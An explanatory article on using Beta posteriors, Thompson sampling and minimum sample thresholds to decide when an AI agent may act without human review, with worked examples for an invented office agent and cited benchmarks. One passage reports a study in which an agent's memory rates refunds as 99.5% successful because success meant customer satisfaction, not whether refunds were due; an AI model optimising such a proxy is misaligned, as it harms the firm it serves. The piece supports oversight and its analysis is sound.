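# Thompson sampling and minimum sample thresholds for estimating the reliability of AI agents by category of action

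## Success rates for each category of action

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, using tools such as a calendar, an email account or a payment system. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". One way to decide which actions an agent should take without anyone's approval is to count successes and failures for each kind of action, and let the agent act alone where the counts show that it is reliable. The Beta-Bernoulli model is a standard statistical method for turning such counts into an estimate with a stated uncertainty. It is often used with Thompson sampling, a rule for choosing between options by drawing a random value from the estimate for each, and with a minimum sample threshold, the number of recorded outcomes below which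 a system does not act on its estimate.

When an agent proposes an action, the system around it can allow the action, ask a person, or apply a fixed rule, such as "a person approves every refund", which is set in advance and ignores the record. In its guide, OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether it can write data, whether its effects are reversible and how much money is at stake, and to use the rating to trigger a pause or a referral to a person. OpenAI also recommends sending sensitive or irreversible actions, such as large refunds, to a person "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". The guide doesn't give a number for that confidence, and the estimate described here is one way to supply it.

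### What an overall rate conceals

A single success rate is a poor guide to the decision because it doesn't show how much an agent's performance varies between kinds of work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 simulated tasks in customer relationship management, the business software that holds client records and orders. A system passed a task only if it met every condition, which could include taking the right actions in the right order and leaving protected records alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 451 tasks (81%), including all 18 sales tasks but only 77 of the 125 customer support tasks (62%). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 also passed 451, but it passed all 21 marketing tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol passed 17, and failed two of the sales tasks.

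Some of this is due to chance. Each system attempted each task once for these figures, and with only 18 sales tasks, one changed outcome moves a system's sales success rate by more than five percentage points. Chance is a less likely explanation for the customer support results, because all sixteen systems scored lower there than they did overall.

Success rates vary even more in office work. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations, most of which newer models have since overtaken, on 206 email and productivity tasks. The best configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 69 tasks, or 33.5%. It passed 8 of 9 tasks about folders, 11 of 15 about writing messages, and 2 of 12 about writing to the calendar. An agent with a 33.5% chance of passing each task would pass at least eight out of nine about once in a thousand tries, so the folder result is unlikely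 to be due to chance, even with sixteen categories to pick from. An owner who knew only the overall rate would keep the agent away from folder tasks, even though it handles them well.

Both benchmarks group whole tasks, and one task may involve several actions. Permissions depend on a smaller unit, the action category, which is a group of agent actions (such as external emails) whose outcomes the system counts together. The benchmarks therefore support keeping separate records for each category, but they don't show how much success rates will differ between actions for any particular agent.

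Keeping separate records for each category does not always help. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mean success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. Suppose one agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the other half, while another has an even chance at each. Both have a success rate of 50%. Dividing the record by category reveals something about the first agent if the categories roughly separate the tasks it can do from those it cannot, but it reveals nothing about the second. The paper also objects that a mean rate counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as equal failures. This objection also applies to rates for each category, because a count of failures does not measure their severity.

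The definition of success matters as much as the choice of categories. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a study of agents that learn from their own history, includes a customer-service agent whose memory lists a success rate for each available action. Refunds have a rate of 99.5% and explanations of the policy a rate of 2%. Success there means a high customer-satisfaction score, so the figures measure how much customers like refunds, not whether a refund was due. In the calculations below, a success is an action that a competent reviewer would accept as correct.

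### From counts to a posterior

The success probability θ is the unknown chance that the agent's next action in a category succeeds. Each action is a Bernoulli trial, which succeeds with probability θ and fails with probability 1 − θ. The simplest model assumes that θ is the same for every action in the category and that, given θ, the outcomes are independent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) treats benchmark questions this way in its basic case. These assumptions are less accurate for an agent in service, because its model, tools and workload may change.

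Since θ is unknown, the method describes it by a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1. The convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b, and a density proportional to

θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1)

When a is large relative to b, most of the probability lies near 1. As a and b grow in proportion, the distribution narrows. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every value of θ is equally plausible.

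Suppose that Beta(a, b) is the prior, the belief about θ before any outcomes, and that the agent then has s successes and f failures. For any given θ, the probability of that particular sequence is θ^s × (1 − θ)^f, one factor for each outcome. By Bayes' theorem the new density is proportional to the old density times this probability:

θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1) × θ^s (1 − θ)^f = θ^(a+s−1) (1 − θ)^(b+f−1)

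The right-hand side has the Beta form, with a + s in place of a and b + f in place of b. Since a density must integrate to 1, its shape determines it completely. The posterior, which is the belief after the outcomes, is therefore exactly Beta(a + s, b + f). The system adds 1 to the first parameter after each success and 1 to the second after each failure. It needs to store only two numbers per category, and it reaches the same posterior whether it adds the outcomes one at a time or all at once.

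Engineers applied this model to hardware long before language-model agents existed. The *Handbook of Bayesian reliability estimation methods* combines counts of passed and failed tests with a Beta prior in the same way, and illustrates its methods with failures of nuclear reactor components.

Write A = a + s and B = b + f for the posterior's parameters. Then

posterior mean = A / (A + B)

posterior variance = A × B / [(A + B)² × (A + B + 1)]

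The posterior mean is the probability that the next action succeeds, accounting for uncertainty about θ. It is a weighted average of the prior mean, a / (a + b), and the raw success rate, which is successes divided by attempts. After n attempts, the raw rate has weight n / (a + b + n), so the prior matters less as n grows.

*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) gives a short example of updating for chains of agents in which a later step may begin before an earlier one has finished. The example starts from Beta(1.4, 0.6), which has a mean of 0.70. Two successes raise the mean to 0.80 and then 0.85, a failure lowers it to 0.68, and another success raises it to 0.73. With eight successes in nine outcomes, the mean would be 0.855, and the observed outcomes would have 82% of the weight.

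A mean alone does not show how much evidence lies behind it. To account for this, a system can use the lower bound, the value that θ exceeds with 95% posterior probability. This is the 5th percentile of the Beta distribution, which statistical software can compute directly. Bowyer and colleagues publish a few lines of Python for the closely related central 95% interval, which leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end instead of 5% at the bottom. They also warn against confusing such an interval with a classical confidence interval, where 95% is how often the procedure would capture the true value over many repetitions. Here, 95% is the probability that this agent's θ lies in the given range, and it is only as good as the record, the model and the prior used to calculate it.

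### An office agent

Take an invented office agent that edits calendars, answers colleagues in chat, writes emails to people outside the firm and issues refunds. Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), its record gives these estimates:

| Action category | Successes | Posterior | Raw success rate | Posterior mean | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar edits | 190 of 200 | Beta(191, 11) | 95% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
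| Chat replies | 46 of 50 | Beta(47, 5) | 92% | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| External emails | 8 of 8 | Beta(9, 1) | 100% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Refunds | 2 of 3 | Beta(3, 2) | 67% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The agent has succeeded in 246 of 261 attempts overall, or 94%. This figure mostly reflects its success rate on calendar edits, which account for 200 of the attempts.

For emails, the posterior is Beta(9, 1), which has density 9θ⁸, so the probability that θ lies below some value x is x⁹. Setting x⁹ = 0.05 gives a lower bound of 0.72. Eight successes out of eight are thus compatible with an agent that gets more than one email in four wrong, although most of the posterior lies well above 0.72. For refunds, the same calculation gives 4x³ − 3x⁴ = 0.05 and a lower bound of 0.25, so the three outcomes rule out very little.

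The order of the categories depends on the column. Emails come first by raw rate and third by lower bound. Emails and chat replies have almost the same posterior mean, but the standard deviation is 0.09 for emails and 0.04 for chat replies, because the agent has a much longer record in chat. Short records often make an agent look more reliable than it is. If the owner required 0.90 before letting the agent act alone, calendar edits, chat replies and emails would all qualify by raw rate, but only calendar edits would qualify by lower bound.

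### The prior as imaginary outcomes

The update rule adds real successes to a and real failures to b, so a prior can be read as a record of imaginary past actions, with a successes and b failures. The uniform prior amounts to one of each, which is why eight successes in eight emails give a mean of 9/10 rather than 1.

The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is lighter, with half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure. Its mathematical attraction is that the rule which produces it yields equivalent priors whether one works with the probability of success or with the odds. Its density rises without limit towards 0 and 1, so it gives more room than the uniform prior to agents that almost always fail or almost always succeed. A sceptical prior leans towards failure from the start. Beta(1, 4), for instance, stands for one success in five imaginary attempts, and might suit a category in which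 mistakes are expensive or similar agents have done badly. The effect on the office agent is as follows, with the posterior mean before the lower bound in each cell:

| Prior | External emails (8 of 8) | Refunds (2 of 3) | Calendar edits (190 of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0.94; 0.79 | 0.63; 0.24 | 0.95; 0.92 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.90; 0.72 | 0.60; 0.25 | 0.95; 0.92 |
| Sceptical, Beta(1, 4) | 0.69; 0.47 | 0.38; 0.13 | 0.93; 0.90 |

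The owner's choice of prior makes little difference after 200 calendar edits, but after eight emails the lower bound ranges from 0.47 to 0.79 depending on the prior. The method allows people to use different priors. In the Bayes Rules textbook chapter *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, three analysts start from different Beta priors and reach different posteriors from the same sample of films. For permissions, this freedom is a reason to fix the prior before looking at the record, because an owner who wants to release the emails could otherwise pick a prior that allows it.

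Developers do not always describe their priors accurately. Strategos, a software library for agent workflows, starts every agent at Beta(2, 2), which its tutorial, lvlup-sw's *Agent Selection*, calls uninformative. That prior gives success and failure equal weight, but it adds four imaginary outcomes and would lower the email bound from 0.72 to 0.64. The tutorial also describes a stored belief of Beta(3, 7) as a 30% success rate over 10 trials, although the parameters include the prior, according to its own code comments. Subtracting the prior leaves one success in six trials, or 17%, so the error is serious here, though it would be harmless after hundreds of outcomes.

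A developer can also set the prior by type of work. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* gives every prior the weight of two imaginary outcomes but varies the mean. The mean ranges from 0.9 for a step that always produces output to 1/3 for a step that routes work to one of three destinations. Priors can also draw on the records of related categories, but this requires a larger statistical model.

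Whether a prior improves the estimate depends on the true value of θ. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-Agent*, compare the expected squared error of the two estimates for a fixed θ and n outcomes. The raw rate is right on average but varies a great deal between small samples. The posterior mean varies less, at the cost of a bias towards the prior mean. Under the uniform prior, the posterior mean has the smaller or equal error exactly when

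θ(1 − θ) ≥ n / (8n + 4)

For one outcome, this holds when θ is between about 0.09 and 0.91. For large n, the range narrows to about 0.15 to 0.85.

This result is awkward because the categories an owner most wants to hand over are those with θ above 0.85. If the agent's true reliability at emails were 0.95, the posterior mean after eight outcomes would have about twice the expected squared error of the raw rate. But squared error treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, and an owner deciding whether to let an agent write to clients unsupervised has reason to worry more about overestimates. At a true reliability of 0.95, the raw rate after eight emails would be 100%, which is too high, about two-thirds of the time. The better argument for the Bayesian treatment here is that it gives a lower bound along with the mean, and the bound reflects how few outcomes have been recorded.

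Wu and colleagues also tested the two approaches as ways of deciding when to revise or retire an agent's reusable instructions. On 40 financial-reasoning tasks, with their own software running the agent, the Bayesian version solved 28 with each of two DeepSeek models, while the raw-rate version solved 15 and 18. With a different framework running the agent, the Bayesian version solved 21 and 26, and the raw-rate version solved 21 and 23. The large gap on their own software is weak evidence for the Beta posterior in particular, because many of the raw-rate runs there ended before producing valid output and the Bayesian runs used more than twice as many tokens. The Bayesian version selected its context with a richer model that also took account of features of each run, and the Beta counts served mainly as a summary for auditors.

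### Estimating and choosing

The posterior is an estimate of reliability, and a system can use it without random sampling. Under a Beta(9, 1) posterior, for example, the office agent's reliability at external emails exceeds 0.9 with probability 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. The posterior is the same whether an owner reports that figure, compares the lower bound with a fixed standard, or ignores both and approves each email in person.

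Thompson sampling chooses among options by drawing one value from each option's posterior and picking the option with the highest draw. In the code that lvlup-sw describes, one component stores the two Beta parameters for each agent and category of task, and a separate component draws from them to decide which agent gets the next job. Replacing the second component would not change the stored estimates.

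A draw for external emails might be 0.97 at one moment and 0.78 at the next, with no change in the record between them, so an owner who treated draws as estimates of reliability would grant and withdraw permission at random. The option with the highest draw may also be too unreliable to run unsupervised, because Thompson sampling always picks an option, even when all of them are poor.

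## How Thompson sampling chooses between actions

Thompson sampling is a solution to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines (the "arms") with unknown chances of paying out and can learn about a machine only by playing it. The machine with the best record so far is the safest choice, but a less familiar one may be better. A firm with several AI agents faces the same problem when it assigns each task to one of them, because it sees how an agent performs only on the tasks that agent receives.

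With a Beta posterior for each option, the procedure is:

1. Draw one random value from each option's posterior.
2. Pick the option with the highest draw.
3. Carry out that option.
4. Record whether it succeeded.
5. Add the outcome to that option's posterior, leave the other posteriors alone and return to step 1.

Each draw is a plausible success probability. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, warn against confusing this probability with a simulated outcome. A draw of 0.8 represents an option that succeeds 80% of the time, not a prediction that the next attempt will succeed. Because the draws come from the posteriors, the chance that an option has the highest draw equals the posterior probability that it is the best option, so an option with an 18% chance of being best is chosen 18% of the time.

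Some outcomes fall between success and failure, such as a task that an agent leaves 70% complete. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) handles these with a weighted coin toss, which counts this outcome as a success with probability 0.7 and as a failure otherwise. The counts of successes and failures therefore remain whole numbers and are correct on average.

William R. Thompson of Yale's pathology department introduced the method in 1933 while working on how to plan research. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, Thompson (1933) saw no objection to using "data, however meagre, as a guide to action required before more can be collected", although he accepted that arguments from a few observations are otherwise open to serious objection. Russo and colleagues describe the original application as dividing experimental effort between two options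 in clinical trials. Researchers largely ignored the method for decades, apart from several independent rediscoveries, until two influential articles showed how well it performed in practice. Companies including Microsoft, Google and Netflix have since used it.

### Choosing between two agents

The Strategos library uses the method to assign tasks to AI agents. By default, it sorts each task into one of seven categories by looking for keywords such as "analyze" or "debug", then draws from the agents' posteriors for that category. In the tutorial by lvlup-sw, the "analyst" agent has 45 successes in 50 trials on analysis tasks, and the "coder" agent has 9 in 20. These totals appear to include the prior, so the posteriors are Beta(45, 5) and Beta(9, 11).

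Suppose a request to analyse sales trends arrives. The selector might draw 0.88 for the analyst and 0.52 for the coder, so it would give the task to the analyst. If the analyst succeeds, its posterior becomes Beta(46, 5) and its mean rises from 0.900 to 0.902. The coder's posterior stays at Beta(9, 11) because the coder did not attempt the task.

With these two posteriors, the coder would be chosen about once in 26,000 selections. But if the firm added a third agent at the library's starting prior of Beta(2, 2), that agent would receive about 3% of analysis tasks at first.

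lvlup-sw's *Thompson Sampling* presents the method as an improvement on hard-coded rules, which can't adapt when performance changes, and on always using the best agent, which never reveals that another has improved. The example supports this only in part. If the analyst got worse, its failures would enter the record and the selector would eventually turn to other agents. But if someone fixed the coder's weakness at analysis, the selector would need about 26,000 further tasks, on average, before giving it another chance. Thompson sampling explores agents with short records. A long, poor record excludes an agent almost as firmly as a fixed rule would, unless the system discounts old outcomes.

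### Greedy choice and upper confidence bounds

The simplest alternative is greedy choice, which replaces each draw with the posterior mean and picks the highest. Russo and colleagues compare the two methods on three options with uniform priors. The first option has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 attempts, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in two of five. Greedy choice picks the first and will probably never try the third, even though five attempts are far too few to rule it out. A common remedy is to pick an option at random some small fraction of the time, but these random picks try the second option as often as the third, even though the second has almost no chance of being best. Thompson sampling picks the first option with a probability of about 0.82, the second with a probability of about 0, and the third with a probability of about 0.18.

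Greedy choice can also keep choosing an inferior option. Russo and colleagues simulated a choice between three options with true success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, running the simulation 10,000 times with 1,000 rounds each time. If greedy choice tries the 0.7 option first and it succeeds twice, that option's posterior mean is 0.75, while the untried options remain at 0.5. Further trials pull the estimate towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the better options may never be tried. In the simulations, greedy choice did not always settle on the best option, whereas Thompson sampling chose it in the final round in the great majority of runs.

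Upper-confidence-bound rules also explore, but without random draws. They score each option by the highest success probability it could plausibly have, then pick the option with the highest score. If the plausible maximum is the 95th percentile of each posterior, the option with 600 successes in 1,000 attempts scores 0.63 and the one with two in five scores 0.73. The rule would choose the second option until failures brought its score below 0.63. A version called Bayes-UCB uses the 1 − 1/t quantile at round t, so it becomes more optimistic over time. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, its long-run performance is as good as any rule can achieve.

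For a firm choosing between agents, the main practical difference is that Thompson sampling is random. An upper-bound rule picks the same agent every time until the record changes. If outcomes take a week to arrive, it sends the whole week's tasks to one agent, while Thompson sampling spreads them according to each agent's chance of being best. But an auditor can reproduce an upper-bound decision from the record alone, while reproducing a Thompson sampling decision also requires the random draws. The selection code in the Strategos tutorial returns the winning draw but not the losing ones.

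Developers sometimes combine Thompson sampling with a warm-up period. *Ballad* (2026), a method for choosing which language model to use in an automated search for heuristics, calls each model a minimum number of times before Thompson sampling starts choosing between them. This resembles a minimum sample threshold, but would have the opposite effect on permissions. A warm-up makes the system use an option to learn about it, whereas a threshold on autonomy stops the system from relying on its estimate until it has enough outcomes.

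### What the regret results guarantee

Researchers judge these rules by their regret. The regret of one choice is the success probability of the best option minus that of the chosen option, and total regret is the sum over all choices. If the best agent succeeds 90% of the time and the system picks one that succeeds 80% of the time, the regret is 0.1 whether or not the chosen agent succeeds at that task.

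For K options and T rounds, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* gives a bound on the expected total regret of Thompson sampling with Beta priors:

expected regret ≤ C × √(K × T × ln T)

where C is a constant. Dividing by T gives an average regret per choice of at most C × √(K × ln T / T), which shrinks towards zero as T grows. When the success probabilities stay fixed, there is also a sharper result. Total regret then grows only in proportion to the logarithm of T, and no rule that performs well across all such problems can do better in the long run. Russo and colleagues note that experiments suggested this before a series of papers proved it. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) and *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) both analyse the version described above, with every option starting at Beta(1, 1).

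These guarantees are weakest when there are few records. With two options, the bound on average regret is 0.30 × C after 100 choices and 0.04 × C after 10,000. Even if C were only 1, the system's average reliability over its first 100 tasks could be 30 percentage points below the best option's without exceeding the bound. Actual performance is usually much better than a worst-case bound, but the bound can't be used to show that.

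Regret also measures performance relative to the best option available. If one agent succeeds at 60% of tasks and another at 50%, a system that always picks the better one has zero regret even though it fails at 40% of tasks. Like a mean success rate, regret ignores how serious each failure is.

The proofs also assume that success probabilities don't change. The *Exploration Policies* documentation for bayesianbandits, another software library, states that the formal guarantees don't directly apply to the settings the library is intended for, where the best option depends on the circumstances, success rates drift and the posteriors are approximate. Strategos calculates exact posteriors within each category, but an update to an agent's model or tools can still change its success probability.

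Even when its assumptions hold, Thompson sampling can be a poor choice if there is too little time to benefit from what it learns. Russo and colleagues give the example of a gambler who plays slot machines only until his friends arrive. If he expects fewer plays than there are machines, he should stay with the best of the few he has tried. A firm that handles ten unusual refunds a year and has a dozen agents to choose from is in much the same position.

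### One agent that acts alone or asks

With a single agent, the choice is whether to let it act alone or ask a person, for example when the office agent proposes an email. The owner can treat asking as an option with a known value, say 0.95, based on how much harm mistakes would do and how much of the reviewer's time asking would take. Because the draw for a known option is always the same number, Thompson sampling only has to draw a value of θ for the category and let the agent act alone if that value exceeds 0.95.

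*IdleSpec* (2026) uses a rule of this form inside an agent. While the agent waits for a tool to respond, it drafts plans using either a "progressive" or a "recovery" strategy. The system keeps a Beta posterior for how often the agent's forecasts favour the progressive strategy, draws from it, and drafts a progressive plan if the draw exceeds 0.5. A bad draw wastes some idle time, which is less serious than when an agent uses the rule to decide whether to act alone or ask, and can end up sending a client an unchecked email.

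Under this rule, the agent acts alone with probability P(θ > 0.95), the share of its posterior that lies above the cut-off:

| Action category | Posterior | Posterior mean | Chance of acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar edits, 190 of 200 | Beta(191, 11) | 0.946 | 0.42 |
| Chat replies, 46 of 50 | Beta(47, 5) | 0.904 | 0.11 |
| External emails, 8 of 8 | Beta(9, 1) | 0.900 | 0.37 |
| Refunds, 2 of 3 | Beta(3, 2) | 0.600 | 0.01 |
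| Any category with no record | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.05 |

For emails, the probability that θ lies below 0.95 is 0.95⁹, or 0.63, so the probability that it lies above 0.95 is 0.37. The other figures follow from an identity between the Beta and binomial distributions. With a uniform prior and f failures in n attempts, P(θ > 0.95) equals the probability that an agent with a true reliability of exactly 0.95 would fail at least f + 1 times in n + 1 attempts. For calendar edits, this is the probability of at least 11 failures in 201 attempts, which is 0.42. For chat replies, it is the probability of at least 5 failures in 51 attempts, which is 0.11.

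Eight successful emails therefore let the agent act alone nearly as often as 200 calendar edits do, and more than three times as often as 50 chat replies do, because the rule depends only on how much of the posterior lies above 0.95. The calendar record is long, but its posterior is centred just below the cut-off, so the decision is close to a coin toss. The chat record is long enough to make a reliability above 0.95 unlikely. The email record is so short that reliabilities on either side of the cut-off remain plausible. An agent that gets one email in five wrong would still have a 17% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, and the rule would then let it send more than a third of its emails unchecked. A failure on the ninth email would cut its chance of acting alone from 0.37 to 0.09.

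The draw depends on the record and a random number, not on the email itself. The emails that the agent sends alone therefore have the same expected success rate, 90%, as the ones that go to a person.

An upper-bound rule would be even more permissive. It would compare the 95th percentile of the posterior with 0.95, and that percentile is above 0.95 for calendar edits, chat replies and emails, so the agent would always handle all three alone. A rule that used the posterior mean instead would send all three to a person, although the mean for calendar edits is less than half a percentage point below 0.95.

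### Whether the agent must act alone to learn

The usual argument for exploration is that the information it produces justifies the losses. Nobody can learn how often a slot machine pays out without playing it, and the coder in Strategos can't improve its record on analysis tasks unless it receives some. If the office agent could build a record of emails only by sending them unsupervised, there would be a good case for letting it send a few.

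When a person reviews an email the agent proposes, the system can record the reviewer's verdict as a success or a failure. If the reviewer approves the email, it goes out and any later consequences become visible too. Thompson defended acting on little data when someone must act before more can be collected, but here the system can collect more without letting the agent act alone.

If someone labels every proposed action correctly, whether the agent runs it alone or a person reviews it first, the record after the next email will be the same whichever the system chooses. The choice therefore cannot affect the information available later, and only the immediate payoff matters. Acting alone has an expected value equal to the posterior mean and asking for review has a value of 0.95, so the system should let the agent act alone only when the mean exceeds 0.95. Choosing at random cannot do better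 than this rule. Each email that the agent sends alone loses 0.05 in expected value, and sampling permits this 37% of the time, for an average loss of about 0.018 per email. The average loss on calendar edits is about a tenth of that, because their mean is so close to the cut-off.

Russo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about bandit problems in general, advising against Thompson sampling when a problem requires little active exploration. They also describe a variant for cautious users, which excludes any option whose expected reward is below a set minimum. In an ordinary bandit, this could exclude an option permanently, because the system would stop observing its outcomes and could learn about it only from similar options. Review avoids this problem because a category below the minimum can still build its record under supervision.

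In practice, the assumption of equal labels probably favours autonomy too much. When the agent acts alone, someone has to check the action afterwards to produce a label, and a busy firm may not do so. Asking a person is then more informative, but Thompson sampling doesn't take that into account. Another example from Russo and colleagues shows how much this can slow learning. One of k options gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing, while an extra option always gives less than 1 but reveals which one gives 1. Thompson sampling never chooses the extra option, because no draw could make it the best. With 100 ordinary options, it would need about 50 attempts, on average, to find the winner, whereas using the extra option once would be enough.

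There are still reasons to explore. Reviewers may approve actions without reading them, which makes their labels less informative, and nobody learns what would have happened if a rejected email had been sent. Some firms also have too many chat replies for people to review. But the owner can account for the time reviews take by lowering the cut-off from 0.95. The case for random exploration is much stronger when choosing between agents, because each task normally provides an outcome for only one of them.

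### Using the posterior mean as a gate

The same choice between a draw and a mean arises in a method for training language models. In *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2027) train models on mathematics problems by having the model attempt each one several times and rewarding the correct attempts. If every attempt fails, the model would learn nothing from the problem, since no attempt is better than the others, so the method replaces one failed attempt with a correct solution from a teacher.

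To decide when to use the teacher's solution, the method starts from a uniform prior and calculates the posterior mean of the success rate, (1 + successes) / (2 + attempts). With the usual eight attempts, the mean is 0.1 after no successes and 0.2 after one. The default threshold is 0.15, so the method uses the teacher's solution only when all eight attempts have failed. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.2 would give the same decisions, so a simple count of successes could replace the Bayesian calculation.

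The researchers used the Beta posterior from Thompson sampling but left out the random draw. They explain that the score is a control signal, not a means of exploration, and that sampling would add variance without changing which groups of attempts the gate selects. The case against sampling is stronger than they suggest, because sampling would change many individual decisions. After eight failures, a draw from the posterior would exceed 0.15 about 23% of the time, and the gate would wrongly stay shut. After one success in eight attempts, a draw would fall below 0.15 about 40% of the time, and the gate would wrongly open. Sampling would also bring no benefit, since the model makes its eight attempts before the gate decides anything.

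The method raised average accuracy for three existing training methods by up to 4.5 percentage points. Those results are for the whole method, including a schedule that gradually withdraws the teacher, so they don't isolate the effect of using means instead of random draws. The reasoning still applies to permissions, where a gate doesn't need randomness if outcomes arrive regardless of the decision.

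### Choosing what to test

If the agent can learn under supervision, bandit methods can help allocate the reviewer's time, which is the scarce resource. The system then aims for the most informative test instead of the action most likely to succeed. *BOTS* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to selecting training tasks for a language model. It draws a success probability for each task and chooses the tasks with draws closest to 0.5, because a model learns most from tasks it solves about half the time.

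*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies Thompson sampling to testing language models. A model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, so the paper treats each prompt as an arm with its own success probability and Beta posterior. The aim is to estimate how many prompts have a success probability above some cut-off. A prompt that has posterior probability p of being above the cut-off adds p(1 − p) to the variance of that number, and this contribution is largest when p is one half. Before each run, the system calculates how much one more outcome from each prompt should reduce the variance, then runs the prompt with the largest expected reduction. The calculation needs a value for each prompt's success probability. The greedy version uses the posterior mean, and the Thompson version uses a random draw from the posterior.

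The researchers compared both versions with taking the prompts in turn, averaging over 1,000 repetitions on each of four benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks involved agents, with 15 household tasks in a simulated environment (ALFWorld) and 27 questions that required web searches (GAIA). On these, the greedy version needed 43–44% fewer runs. On MT-Bench, which compared two models' replies to 80 prompts, it needed less than half as many runs. On JailbreakBench, with 100 harmful requests and a cut-off of 0.95, neither version reduced the number of runs much, because the model refused nearly all of the requests almost every time. With cut-offs of 0.8 or lower, the greedy version needed 54–84% fewer runs.

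Thompson sampling also beat taking the prompts in turn, but was slightly less efficient than the greedy version. At one budget on the household tasks, the average error in the estimated number of tasks above the cut-off was 0.13 for greedy, 0.25 for Thompson sampling and 0.38 for taking turns. The calculation already favours uncertain prompts, so the random draws added little.

In a single run, the agent answered 17 of the 27 web-search questions correctly, but after repeated runs, the most probable number of questions with a success probability above 0.9 was only 6. Repeated tests matter because an agent with an even chance of answering a question correctly will often pass it once. An owner who granted autonomy after one pass would be mistaking a single success for high reliability.

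The office agent's owner can use the same calculation to choose which category to review next. For emails, p is 0.37, so p(1 − p) is 0.233. Another success would raise p to 0.40 and p(1 − p) to 0.240, while a failure would lower them to 0.09 and 0.079. With the posterior mean of 0.9 as the probability of success, the expected value of p(1 − p) after one more review is 0.224, a reduction of about 0.009. The reductions for calendar edits, chat replies and refunds are about 0.0007, 0.0005 and 0.0001. Reviewing one more email is therefore expected to reduce p(1 − p) about twelve times as much as reviewing one more calendar edit.

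Refunds come last despite having the shortest record, because one failure in three attempts already makes a reliability above 0.95 very unlikely, and a fourth outcome would hardly change that. An owner who wanted an accurate estimate of the agent's reliability on refunds, not just whether it exceeds 0.95, would need a different criterion. Emails are reviewed first here because their reliability is uncertain, whereas under Thompson sampling the same uncertainty would let more than a third of them go out unchecked.

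## Why small samples make estimates overconfident

A short record can make an agent look more reliable than it is for three reasons. The usual formula for error bars is inaccurate when there are few failures, owners tend to pick out the categories that look best, and outcomes that the system counts separately may succeed or fail together. Using a prior largely fixes the error bars, but it corrects for the owners' selection only under certain conditions and doesn't correct for linked outcomes.

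### Error bars that vanish

The most common way to put error bars on a success rate treats the rate as if it followed a normal distribution. If p is the raw success rate after n attempts, the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The central limit theorem justifies this formula for large n, because the average of many independent outcomes is approximately normal. For the office agent's 46 good chat replies out of 50, the formula gives a plausible interval of 0.845 to 0.995. For two good refunds out of three, it gives 0.13 to 1.20, which includes impossible values above 1. For eight good emails out of eight, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has no width and puts the agent's reliability at exactly 100%.

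This happens most often with good agents. An agent with a true reliability of 0.95 gets eight out of eight emails right 66% of the time, and the interval then misses 0.95. The interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but here it does so only about 34% of the time.

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value. To measure it, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies evenly from the range 0 to 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 outcomes. Even with 100 outcomes, the normal-approximation interval covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. An exact calculation for the same set-up gives coverage of about 77% with ten outcomes and 50% with three. Most of the shortfall at 100 outcomes comes from datasets with no failures or no successes, where the interval has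 zero width.

Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed outcomes many times to see how much the rate varies, have the same weakness. If all eight observed outcomes are successes, every resample also contains eight successes, so the interval has zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues also found these failures in published results from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents. In its 20-question benchmark, a model must spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. For several older models, including versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the normal-approximation intervals either had zero width or extended outside the range 0 to 1.

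The researchers recommend either a Bayesian interval from the Beta posterior or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, using the standard error that θ itself implies. That standard error is above zero for any θ between 0 and 1, so a perfect record no longer rules out every lower value. After n successes in n attempts, the interval runs from n / (n + 3.84) to 1. For 20 successes in 20 attempts, the Wilson interval and the central 95% Bayesian interval under a uniform prior both start at 0.84. For the eight emails, the Wilson interval starts at 0.68 and the Bayesian interval at 0.66.

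Both methods had close to the right coverage at every sample size in the main simulation. The Bayesian interval was guaranteed to, because the researchers drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior. Their tests with other distributions are more informative. When the true accuracies clustered around 0.83, for example, the Bayesian intervals were too wide for small samples, though this improved quickly with more data. An interval that is too wide makes an owner more cautious than necessary, which is safer than making them overconfident.

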